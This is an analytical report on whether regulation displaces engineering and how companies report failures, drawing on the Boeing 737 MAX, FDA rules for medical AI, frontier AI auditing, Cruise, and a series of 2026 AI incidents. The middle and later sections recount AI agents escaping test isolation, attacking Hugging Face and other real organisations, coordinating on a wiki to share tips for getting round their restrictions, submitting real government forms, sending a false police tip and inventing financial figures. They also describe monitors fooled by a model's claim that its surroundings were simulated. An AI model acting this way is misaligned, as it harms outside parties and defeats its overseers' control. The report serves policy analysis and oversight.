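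The Boeing 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, which made the nose more inclined to rise when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. This affected whether the aircraft met the rules on handling. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail to push the nose down. Boeing made this design change largely to comply, and it introduced a new hazard. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both 737 MAX accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots struggled to raise it. A version of MCAS on a military tanker compared two sensors.

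Besides the certificate, pilot training gave Boeing a reason to keep the MAX close to the older 737. The FAA decides how much training pilots need to move from one version to another, and Boeing wanted a computer lesson to be enough. It promised Southwest Airlines, a major customer, $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a worry that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed.

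In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. The original could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed, while the new version could move it by 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. That year Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists didn't know about the expansion, and the agency agreed. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

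There is some evidence that the training goal kept a safety feature off the aircraft. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained internally in 2019 that managers had rejected a system for calculating airspeed from other data, which might have helped detect false sensor readings. He said they had objected to its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. This is a direct example of a compliance requirement discouraging an engineering improvement, but the evidence is one engineer's account, and the cost alone might have stopped the project.

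The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the findings of an 18-month investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. Boeing and the FAA had both said that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". They blamed production pressure and concealment at Boeing, wrong assumptions about MCAS, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers.

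One of those assumptions was that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, which therefore found the aircraft compliant without some of the facts it needed. Better rules would not have helped officials who had been misled, but the FAA would have discovered the problem if it had run the same simulator test itself.

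Commercial pressure alone explains much of this. Airbus's success made Boeing hurry, and airlines would have preferred cheaper training under any set of rules. The training rule also mattered because it set a threshold. If a change left the MAX just similar enough to the older 737, it cost Boeing nothing in training, but a slightly larger change could have cost it $1 million for each aircraft it sold to Southwest. Boeing therefore had an incentive to make MCAS sound less new than it was and to avoid features that would need explaining to pilots. That incentive would have disappeared if the FAA had required simulator training for every new version of an aircraft, or if Boeing had been willing to pay.

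It is harder to blame the training threshold for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The software could have compared both sensors without necessarily changing what pilots learned, and the safety assessment had underestimated what a false reading could do. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and to act only once per event. The FAA also required simulator training.

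### Medical software that its maker hesitates to improve

The FDA has concluded that its rules for medical devices can draw attention away from quality. In 2011 it reviewed its data on device quality and asked its own staff and manufacturers what stood in the way of improvement. It found that manufacturers concentrated on meeting regulatory requirements rather than adopting the best methods for making good devices, and it started a programme called the Case for Quality in response. The finding is more credible than the same complaint from manufacturers, who have an interest in making it, because a regulator has little reason to exaggerate the side effects of its own enforcement. However, the FDA based the finding on reviews and conversations, and did not measure how many injuries the misplaced effort had caused.

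Under a voluntary scheme that grew out of the programme, outside appraisers assess how capable a manufacturer's processes are, rather than look for violations. Participating companies can avoid some routine FDA inspections and get faster decisions on certain manufacturing changes. In 2025 the FDA issued guidance on the software that companies use in their factories and quality systems. It encourages them to test most rigorously where a failure could endanger patients, and to accept simpler tests and shorter records elsewhere. Both measures are meant to free engineers' time for design. However, the companies that volunteer for the scheme may be those that already cared most about quality, in which case their results would not show what the scheme achieved.

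The problem is worse for medical AI because manufacturers can improve it after sale by training it on new data. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like the amended certificate for the 737 MAX, this clearance builds on the approval of an older product. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends preparing the application or answering questions.

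The maker of a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans discovers that it misses more bleeds in images from a new model of scanner. Retraining the program on 5,000 of those images would correct the fault, but it would also change the program's performance on images from every other scanner, so the maker would probably need a new clearance. Sending hospitals a notice to take extra care with that scanner would be much quicker. The maker might send the notice and leave the retraining for a larger update the following year, and until then radiologists would have to remember the warning.

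The rules allow some repairs without a new clearance. A maker can usually strengthen a program's security if the change has no other effect, and can correct a fault that merely stopped the program from meeting the specification the FDA cleared. Requiring clearance also prevents harm, because retraining can make a program worse. The version that reads the new scanner's images well might start to miss small bleeds in children, and an outside reviewer might notice this before a hospital does.

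Predetermined change control plans are an attempt to keep the review while removing the delay. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve them in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and it has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and how users will receive it
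- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The maker of the brain-scan program might have promised to retrain it for new scanners, test each version on 2,000 scans the program had never processed, and release a version only if it found at least 95% of the bleeds and did no worse than the old one in any age group. The maker could then send each new version to hospitals as soon as it passed. Compliance and engineering would require the same work, because the engineers would use the same test to satisfy the regulator and to find out whether the new version was better.

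A plan covers only what the maker foresaw. If the program failed because hospitals had started using it on patients who had just had surgery, updating it for those patients would count as a new use, and the maker would have to apply again. A weak plan could also authorise a series of updates that each pass an easy test. Much therefore depends on whether the FDA's reviewers understand the product well enough to reject a weak plan. Regulators have the same difficulty with safety cases.

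Few manufacturers have used the option. Of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list at the end of 2024, only a small minority had an authorised plan. Many of the devices were older than the law, and some makers may see no need to update a product that works. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers would need to go beyond counting plans and compare how quickly makers with and without a plan correct known faults, and how often their updates introduce new ones.

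### What an auditor would need to see at an AI company

General-purpose AI models can write software or answer medical questions without having been built for either, and most of them don't need anything like an aircraft certificate or a medical device clearance. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside assessors mostly work from public information and public products. A company that grants more access can strongly influence when it is assessed, what the assessment covers and whether the result is published. The paper proposes audits of companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the most advanced, but warns that such audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

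The main safeguard Brundage and colleagues propose is to give auditors access to five kinds of non-public information. Each kind could reveal something about the open connection that the hypothetical company's signed checklists leave out.

| What the auditor examines | What it could reveal at the invented company |
|---|---|
| Governance records | Whether the managers who approved a test had been told about the connection |
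| Staff interviews | Whether engineers open the route when downloads are slow |
| Allocation of computing power | Whether some tests ran on machines missing from the company's list |
| Training processes | Whether the model had practised breaking into computers |
| Model internals | Whether the model can tell that it is being tested |

They also want auditors to judge the whole company instead of a single model, because models can cause harm without ever going on sale, for example by escaping during a test. Dobbe similarly recommends that designers look for hazards in the system around a model, including the people and institutions that control it. He defines a hazard as any state the system should never be in, so the open connection is a hazard whichever model the company is testing.

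Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. The second level requires more non-public information and an assessment of risks across the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An audit at the lower levels could miss a test result that a company had decided to keep to itself, as Boeing did during certification.

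An audit can also go out of date within days, when a company updates a model or someone reconfigures a server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Software could monitor the parts that change quickly, and auditors could return after a serious incident or a major release. On the test computers, a program might try to reach the internet every hour and alert the auditor if it succeeds. Staff could not prepare for such a check the way companies prepare for an annual visit.

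The companies would probably pay for their own audits, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and create a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms. It also recommends research into other ways to pay auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. McGregor and Weil, who place different emphasis on liability, both contributed, although according to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

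A thorough audit creates the kind of record that company lawyers fear. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to directors, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to the public. They also want safe harbours for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, without leaving a gap in liability. Safe harbours would protect the person who finds the open connection, but the company would still have the report on file. It might close the connection quickly, or negotiate a narrower audit next time.

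Whether compliance work already displaces engineering at AI companies is unknown. No published study appears to have measured how their safety staff divide their time between documents and design, or to have classified the corrective actions after their incidents as Hibbert and colleagues did for hospitals. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their safety frameworks, not how their engineers spend their time. The argument for displacement therefore relies on comparisons with other industries, which may overstate or understate the problem. An AI company can change its software quickly and without outside approval, so it has less reason than Boeing to leave a design alone. But its customers, insurers and governments are starting to ask for more evidence of safety, and a company that hires many people to write that evidence may still have trouble finding the few it needs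 to rebuild a test environment.

Auditors could collect the missing data during their normal work. At the invented company, an auditor could list every corrective action from the past year, mark whether each one changed a system or a document, and then test whether ten that the company had recorded as complete had removed the hazard.

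## Do AI companies report their own failures?

An auditor reviewing a company's corrective actions starts from the incidents the company recorded, and outsiders usually know about fewer of those incidents. An AI company owns the logs of what its models did, so regulators, and even the people whose computers a model has accessed, depend on the company to report its own failures, much as an airline depends on its pilots to report theirs.

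Unlike a pilot, the company can also redesign whatever went wrong, so there is less reason to protect it. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of whether companies report without special protection. An older case shows how much a company can leave out even when the law requires it to report.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

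Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging or the manoeuvre that caused it, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff played the full video to officials but didn't mention the dragging, because they expected the officials to see it for themselves. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator and out of its statements to journalists.

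In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to deceive. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the finding on intent deserves some caution, though the rest of the report is hard on the company. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, while federal prosecutors deferred the case. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the road-safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission.

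These sums, about $2.1 million in total, mattered less than the loss of permission to operate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The state cited the safety of the cars as well as the missing information, so a candid account might not have saved the permits. Cruise's cars had kept driving in San Francisco for three weeks before the suspension, and the state officials who could have stopped them say they didn't know about the dragging for part of that time. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash.

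A just culture for Cruise's employees would have made little difference, because the information had already reached the top of the company but had not reached its regulators. Cruise was fined for misleading reports rather than for the collision, which a human driver had started, so a law protecting companies' honest reports wouldn't have covered what it told regulators.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems, on machines meant to keep the agents isolated. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face announced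 the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably done it, and said so publicly the next day. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, but OpenAI made its statement only ten days after the attack began.

Another group of OpenAI's agents had already been using DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From 24 May the agents wrote thousands of posts there, sharing answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them and tips for getting round their restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), someone using OpenAI's network in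 San Francisco first browsed the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI said nothing publicly until after researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published them on 4 September. It confirmed its role the next day.

Anthropic's test breaches resemble the invented company's near miss, except that Anthropic's models used the open connection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies but entered the systems of three real organisations. One model obtained login credentials and got into a database containing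 several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and a third broke into a company's online application after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January, which its first search had missed.

In October Anthropic reported less serious cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. It couldn't load the copy, so it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In another test, Anthropic told a model to invent tasks and carry them out on random web pages. The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.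 A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

| Event | Occurred | Company detected it | Affected parties knew | Published | First to make it public | Lag from first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 10 days |
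| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | A moderator noticed in June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 103 days |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic began telling them on 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August or September | By publication | September | Anthropic | 7 to 8 months |
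| Anthropic's model submits visa forms | May and August | By early October | By publication | 9 October | Anthropic | 4 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day | 83 days |

Google and Meta also had breaches during tests. The Indian Express says Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened.

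### What moved each company to speak

Most of these delays happened either because the company hadn't noticed the failure or because it had noticed but not reported it. Anthropic's false police tip went undetected for 72 of the 83 days before publication. Anthropic published its first three breaches within six days of finding them, although the earliest dated from April. OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki within a month, and then about 75 days passed before outsiders published the story. Legal protection might help companies report known failures sooner, but Anthropic needed better monitoring, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

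OpenAI's admission of its part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's first search of its own test records. Anthropic started on 23 July, two days after the admission, and found the three breaches the next day among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for a long time, so its report is good evidence that a company will sometimes disclose its failures without any promise of immunity.

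Anthropic also had something to gain from reporting the breaches. In its July report, the company contrasted them with OpenAI's, stressing that it had found the breaches itself, that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped after recognising that a target was real. Even an honest report can help a company avoid blame, because the company chooses the comparison.

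The Hugging Face attack was already public when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Hugging Face could investigate the break-in itself, so silence would have been risky. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not address what executives did. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

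OpenAI said it had classed the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research papers and in the documents it publishes with new models. It handled the attack on Hugging Face through its security procedure instead, and disclosed it a day after tracing it. This explanation has some merit, because OpenAI had published examples of similar behaviour before. But a moderator who had spent part of June deleting posts by OpenAI's agents had an interest in knowing where they came from, whichever department handled the matter. The classification worked somewhat like General Motors' preference for "issue" over "defect", since the choice of category determined whether the company seemed to have a duty to tell anyone.

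### Did the consequences discourage later reports?

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face prompted two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, to write to the company asking whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. In Australia, a hearing followed the news that OpenAI's agents had reached a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

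On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have started as a penalty for that disclosure. The disclosure may still have given the investigators more to ask about.

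Anthropic's October report also drew criticism. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees advanced AI, complained of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* (quotation translated from Russian). The force told developers to notify those affected and deal with incidents quickly. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

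Much of this criticism was about silence or delay. The police complained that they had heard too late, and the public anger over the wiki was largely about OpenAI's failure to mention it. Such criticism gives companies a reason to report sooner. Like Denmark's air traffic controllers, AI companies now risk someone else reporting first, because researchers can search a wiki's edit history or a victim's logs.

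No public evidence shows that the inquiries discouraged later reports. More reports appeared after July than before, including a report of Anthropic's fourth breach, six cases OpenAI published in September, and Anthropic's account of the forms and the police tip. But the increase, like a rise in a hospital's error reports, is hard to interpret. The companies had started looking harder for incidents, and their agents may also have been causing more of them.

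OpenAI's silence about the wiki comes closest to evidence of a chilling effect, but the dates don't fit well. If its staff found the posts on 21 June, they had already been quiet for a month when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The reaction to that disclosure might have prolonged the silence but couldn't have started it. However, OpenAI may have feared consequences before it disclosed the attack.

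Fear could also make reports vaguer, even if companies file just as many. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as an engineer. Cruise, for example, filed its reports but left out the worst fact. Detecting this effect would require comparing published reports with the internal records behind them, which only a court, a regulator or an outside investigator with good access could do.

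The case for protecting people who report rests partly on measured falls in reporting after prosecutions, such as the fall in the Netherlands. Nobody has shown a similar fall for AI companies, and six events are too few to reveal one. Researchers could measure whether companies take longer to publish incidents they have detected after an inquiry opens than before, and count how many incidents outsiders discover first.

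### Why few incidents appear in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about important risks and events. A 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* looked for 307 AI incidents in companies' filings with the securities regulator and found that the companies had disclosed seven of them, or about 2%. This does not necessarily mean that they hid the rest.

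Leaving an incident out of a filing doesn't prove that a company was hiding it. Researchers can only trace incidents they have already heard of, so the omission didn't keep those incidents secret. Under American securities law, companies are also expected to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which depends more on money than on harm. A chatbot giving one customer dangerous medical advice is a serious incident, but it may make no visible difference to the accounts of a company that earns $100 billion a year. A company can also describe a type of risk in general terms without mentioning a particular event.

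Private companies don't have to file such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents in the table, were both private at the time. An incident that a company concealed would also be missing from the 307, so the study can't measure concealment. It does show that an investor who relied on filings would learn very little about how a company's AI systems fail.

Anthropic's position is changing because in late October it filed a registration statement for a planned sale of shares to the public. Under American law, investors who buy such shares can sue a company if that document omits an important fact, even if the omission was innocent. This is one of the few cases where liability gives a company a reason to report an incident. A lawyer preparing the statement has to ask which incidents could matter to investors, and including an incident from an engineer's old report carries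 less legal risk than leaving it out. This protection doesn't extend to the organisations whose computers a model entered.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, eleven days after it had confirmed the wiki episode. The framework is a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or added them to the documentation for a new model.

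Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible misalignment incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. Each case goes into one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

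| Track | Which cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little more investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify outsiders or carry out a broader safety review | No fixed deadline |

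Under these deadlines, OpenAI would have disclosed several past incidents sooner. It released six reports with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for some of the incidents. OpenAI discovered one on 9 August, 38 days before publication; another on 9 July, 69 days before; and at least two more on 25 May, 114 days before. In one of the May cases, a model that failed to find some earnings figures made them up and presented them as real. The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025.

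The scheme has no deadline for larger investigations, so serious incidents can go unreported for a long time. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into this track. It is less clear which track would have applied to the wiki posts. On the twelve-day track, a deadline counted from 21 June would have fallen in early July, about two months before the researchers published. But the posts affected somebody else's website, so OpenAI could reasonably have put them on the track without a deadline. A company needs more time to investigate a complicated break-in, but it could still commit to publishing a short notice within a few days and the full account later.

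The framework also leaves the decision to publish with people who work for OpenAI. An employee who disagrees may still take the matter to a government authority under OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns, published in January. A board that only hears about the published cases won't know how many the reviewers rejected. OpenAI could publish that number, and the number of cases waiting in each track, without describing any of the rejected cases.

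The company warned that its first six reports didn't cover every known case or the full range of severity. It also said that neither the reports nor a change in next year's total should be taken as a guide to how often its models misbehave.

One strength of the framework is that OpenAI intends to publish problems before it has fully explained or corrected them. Other developers can then check their own systems for the same weakness, as Anthropic did in July. Anthropic says it is setting up its own regular process, with criteria for what it reports and when. Neither scheme lets outsiders require a company to publish a case.

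### Outside investigators

An independent investigation can partly make up for this, depending on what the company lets the investigators see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. The researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices.

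David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for future access, which gives them a reason to be gentle. Auditors paid by the companies they examine have the same conflict of interest. This conflict doesn't show that METR softened its findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI.

Anthropic gave METR more freedom to investigate the company's four breaches. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic still chose its investigator, but METR has a better chance of finding further breaches than an investigator who can only look at that period.

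### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found signs of internet access. In its July report, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On that view, isolating the test computers properly would solve most of the problem, and Anthropic thinks it would have prevented all four breaches.

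Anthropic also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". This extends the idea of a just culture from employees to a supplier, Irregular, which had helped to leave the connection open. Anthropic needed Irregular's records and cooperation to find out how that had happened, and might have lost both if the two companies had argued publicly about fault.

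In September Anthropic changed its diagnosis, saying it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers had since rerun parts of the test with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to recklessness and to a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that let the task continue.

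The first diagnosis was mistaken partly because Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. Short deadlines, such as OpenAI's target of six business days, risk this kind of error. The early report did little harm, since Anthropic had already stopped the tests and corrected its account within about six weeks. If it had waited until September, other developers would not have known during those weeks to check their own test environments.

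Several of the responses count as design changes, and a few have been through some kind of test.

| Response | Closest level in the hierarchy of controls | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the false police tip | Elimination | That test can't send another tip |
| Anthropic changed how it trains its models | Substitution | Newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of simulated runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5 |
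| Anthropic hardened its test environments | Engineering control | Anthropic expects it to prevent similar breaches |
| Anthropic added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen | Engineering control | They reliably caught the behaviour from the breaches when Anthropic tested them |
| Anthropic set requirements for outside test partners | Administrative control | No results published |
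| OpenAI introduced new monitoring for models in internal use | Engineering control, if it blocks actions | It caught considerably more misaligned actions in a small replay of earlier cases |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Claude Opus 5, one of the newer models, came out in July, before Anthropic could have retrained it in response to the breaches. Its lower rate shows that training can improve this behaviour, but it isn't a result of lessons from those incidents. The tests were also simulations, and the models said so before they did anything harmful, so they might behave differently on real systems.

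Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards. They missed the Mythos 5 breach because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A company that had installed these monitors and recorded the action as complete would have passed a process measure but failed an outcome measure. Anthropic found the weakness by replaying the real incident. OpenAI tested its own monitoring the same way and judged the missed actions to be of low severity, although in one of them a model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

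Anthropic ran its widest search for further breaches after someone preparing files for METR noticed that the first search had missed some records. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious. The timing suggests that an outside investigation can improve a company's own work before the investigators have found anything.

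OpenAI announced in August that it, too, had paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi, that a larger training run would stay on hold while the company put new safeguards in place. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Any protection that outlasts a pause depends on what the engineers change before they restart training.

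Despite the new safeguards, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had tools such as a web browser. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

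## Which reporting rules protect candour and still hold companies to account?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish about their models' breaches, and when. A law could make those choices for them, but it would also make them write down facts that a victim's lawyer or a prosecutor could use against them. Governments have four main ways to get companies to report despite this legal risk.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves to victims and prosecutors | How a company could abuse it |
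|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory report | Nothing by itself, though some laws keep the report confidential or out of court | All other evidence, and often the report too | Describe an event so that it falls below the threshold, or file a vague report |
| Voluntary confidential report | The reporter's identity, and usually the report | Evidence from any other source | Report trivial events and cite their number as proof of openness |
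| Safe harbour | The company, from a penalty or from liability | Whatever claims the rule doesn't cover | Report only when discovery is likely, or meet the conditions only on paper |
| Independent investigation | Witnesses, because the investigators can't punish them, and often the final report | The underlying facts, and separate lawsuits or prosecutions | Withhold evidence, or influence investigators who need its experts |

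Compulsory reporting doesn't rely on goodwill, and it spares a careful company from being the only one that admits to failures. Much depends on the threshold for reporting, because the company usually makes the first judgement about whether an event is serious enough. Even when an event meets the threshold, a company can file a report that omits the worst fact, as Cruise did.

Voluntary confidential reporting works best when the body that receives the reports has no power to punish, as in NASA's system for American pilots. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. How they use it is unclear. If the invented AI company belonged to this group, it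 could warn its competitors about the download server within a day, but the agreement would not get the warning to the people whose computers a model might reach.

A safe harbour gives the company itself a reason to report. It needs a deadline, like the ten days that American pilots have, because otherwise a company could withhold a finished report until a journalist asked about the problem.

The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how a government can separate investigation from punishment. The Board can't fine anyone, and American law keeps its final report out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the investigation, but the Board excludes their lawyers and insurers. These experts know the aircraft, but they may favour explanations that suit their employers. The Board can only recommend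 changes, so another authority has to order them.

Investigators can leave punishment to others and still ask why executives ignored a warning. But the outside researchers who examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face agreed not to consider whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew at the time, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The safety board has no such restriction, and it criticised Uber's managers as well as the test driver in Tempe.

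### Barring the use of a report is different from granting immunity

If a law bars victims from using a report in court, they lose one piece of evidence but can still sue. If it gives the company immunity, they can't recover anything, however good their evidence is.

An American road-safety law protects candid reporting without removing liability. To get candid lists of dangerous roads, Congress barred lawyers from obtaining or using the records that local governments compile when they apply for certain federal safety money. In 1996 a woman died at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, for which the county had already sought such money, and her husband sued. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the bar but held that it didn't cover records that another agency, such as the sheriff's office, had collected for its own purposes. The county could still be liable, and her family could look for evidence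 from other sources.

Suppose a model escapes through the invented company's open connection and causes $50 million of harm after managers ignored the engineer's report. Under the negligence rule described earlier, in which courts judged documents, victims have a 60% chance of winning with the report and a 20% chance without it. Barring use of the report therefore cuts their expected compensation from $30 million to $10 million, and immunity cuts it to nothing. Under strict liability, they would lose little if the report were barred, but immunity would cost them the full $50 million.

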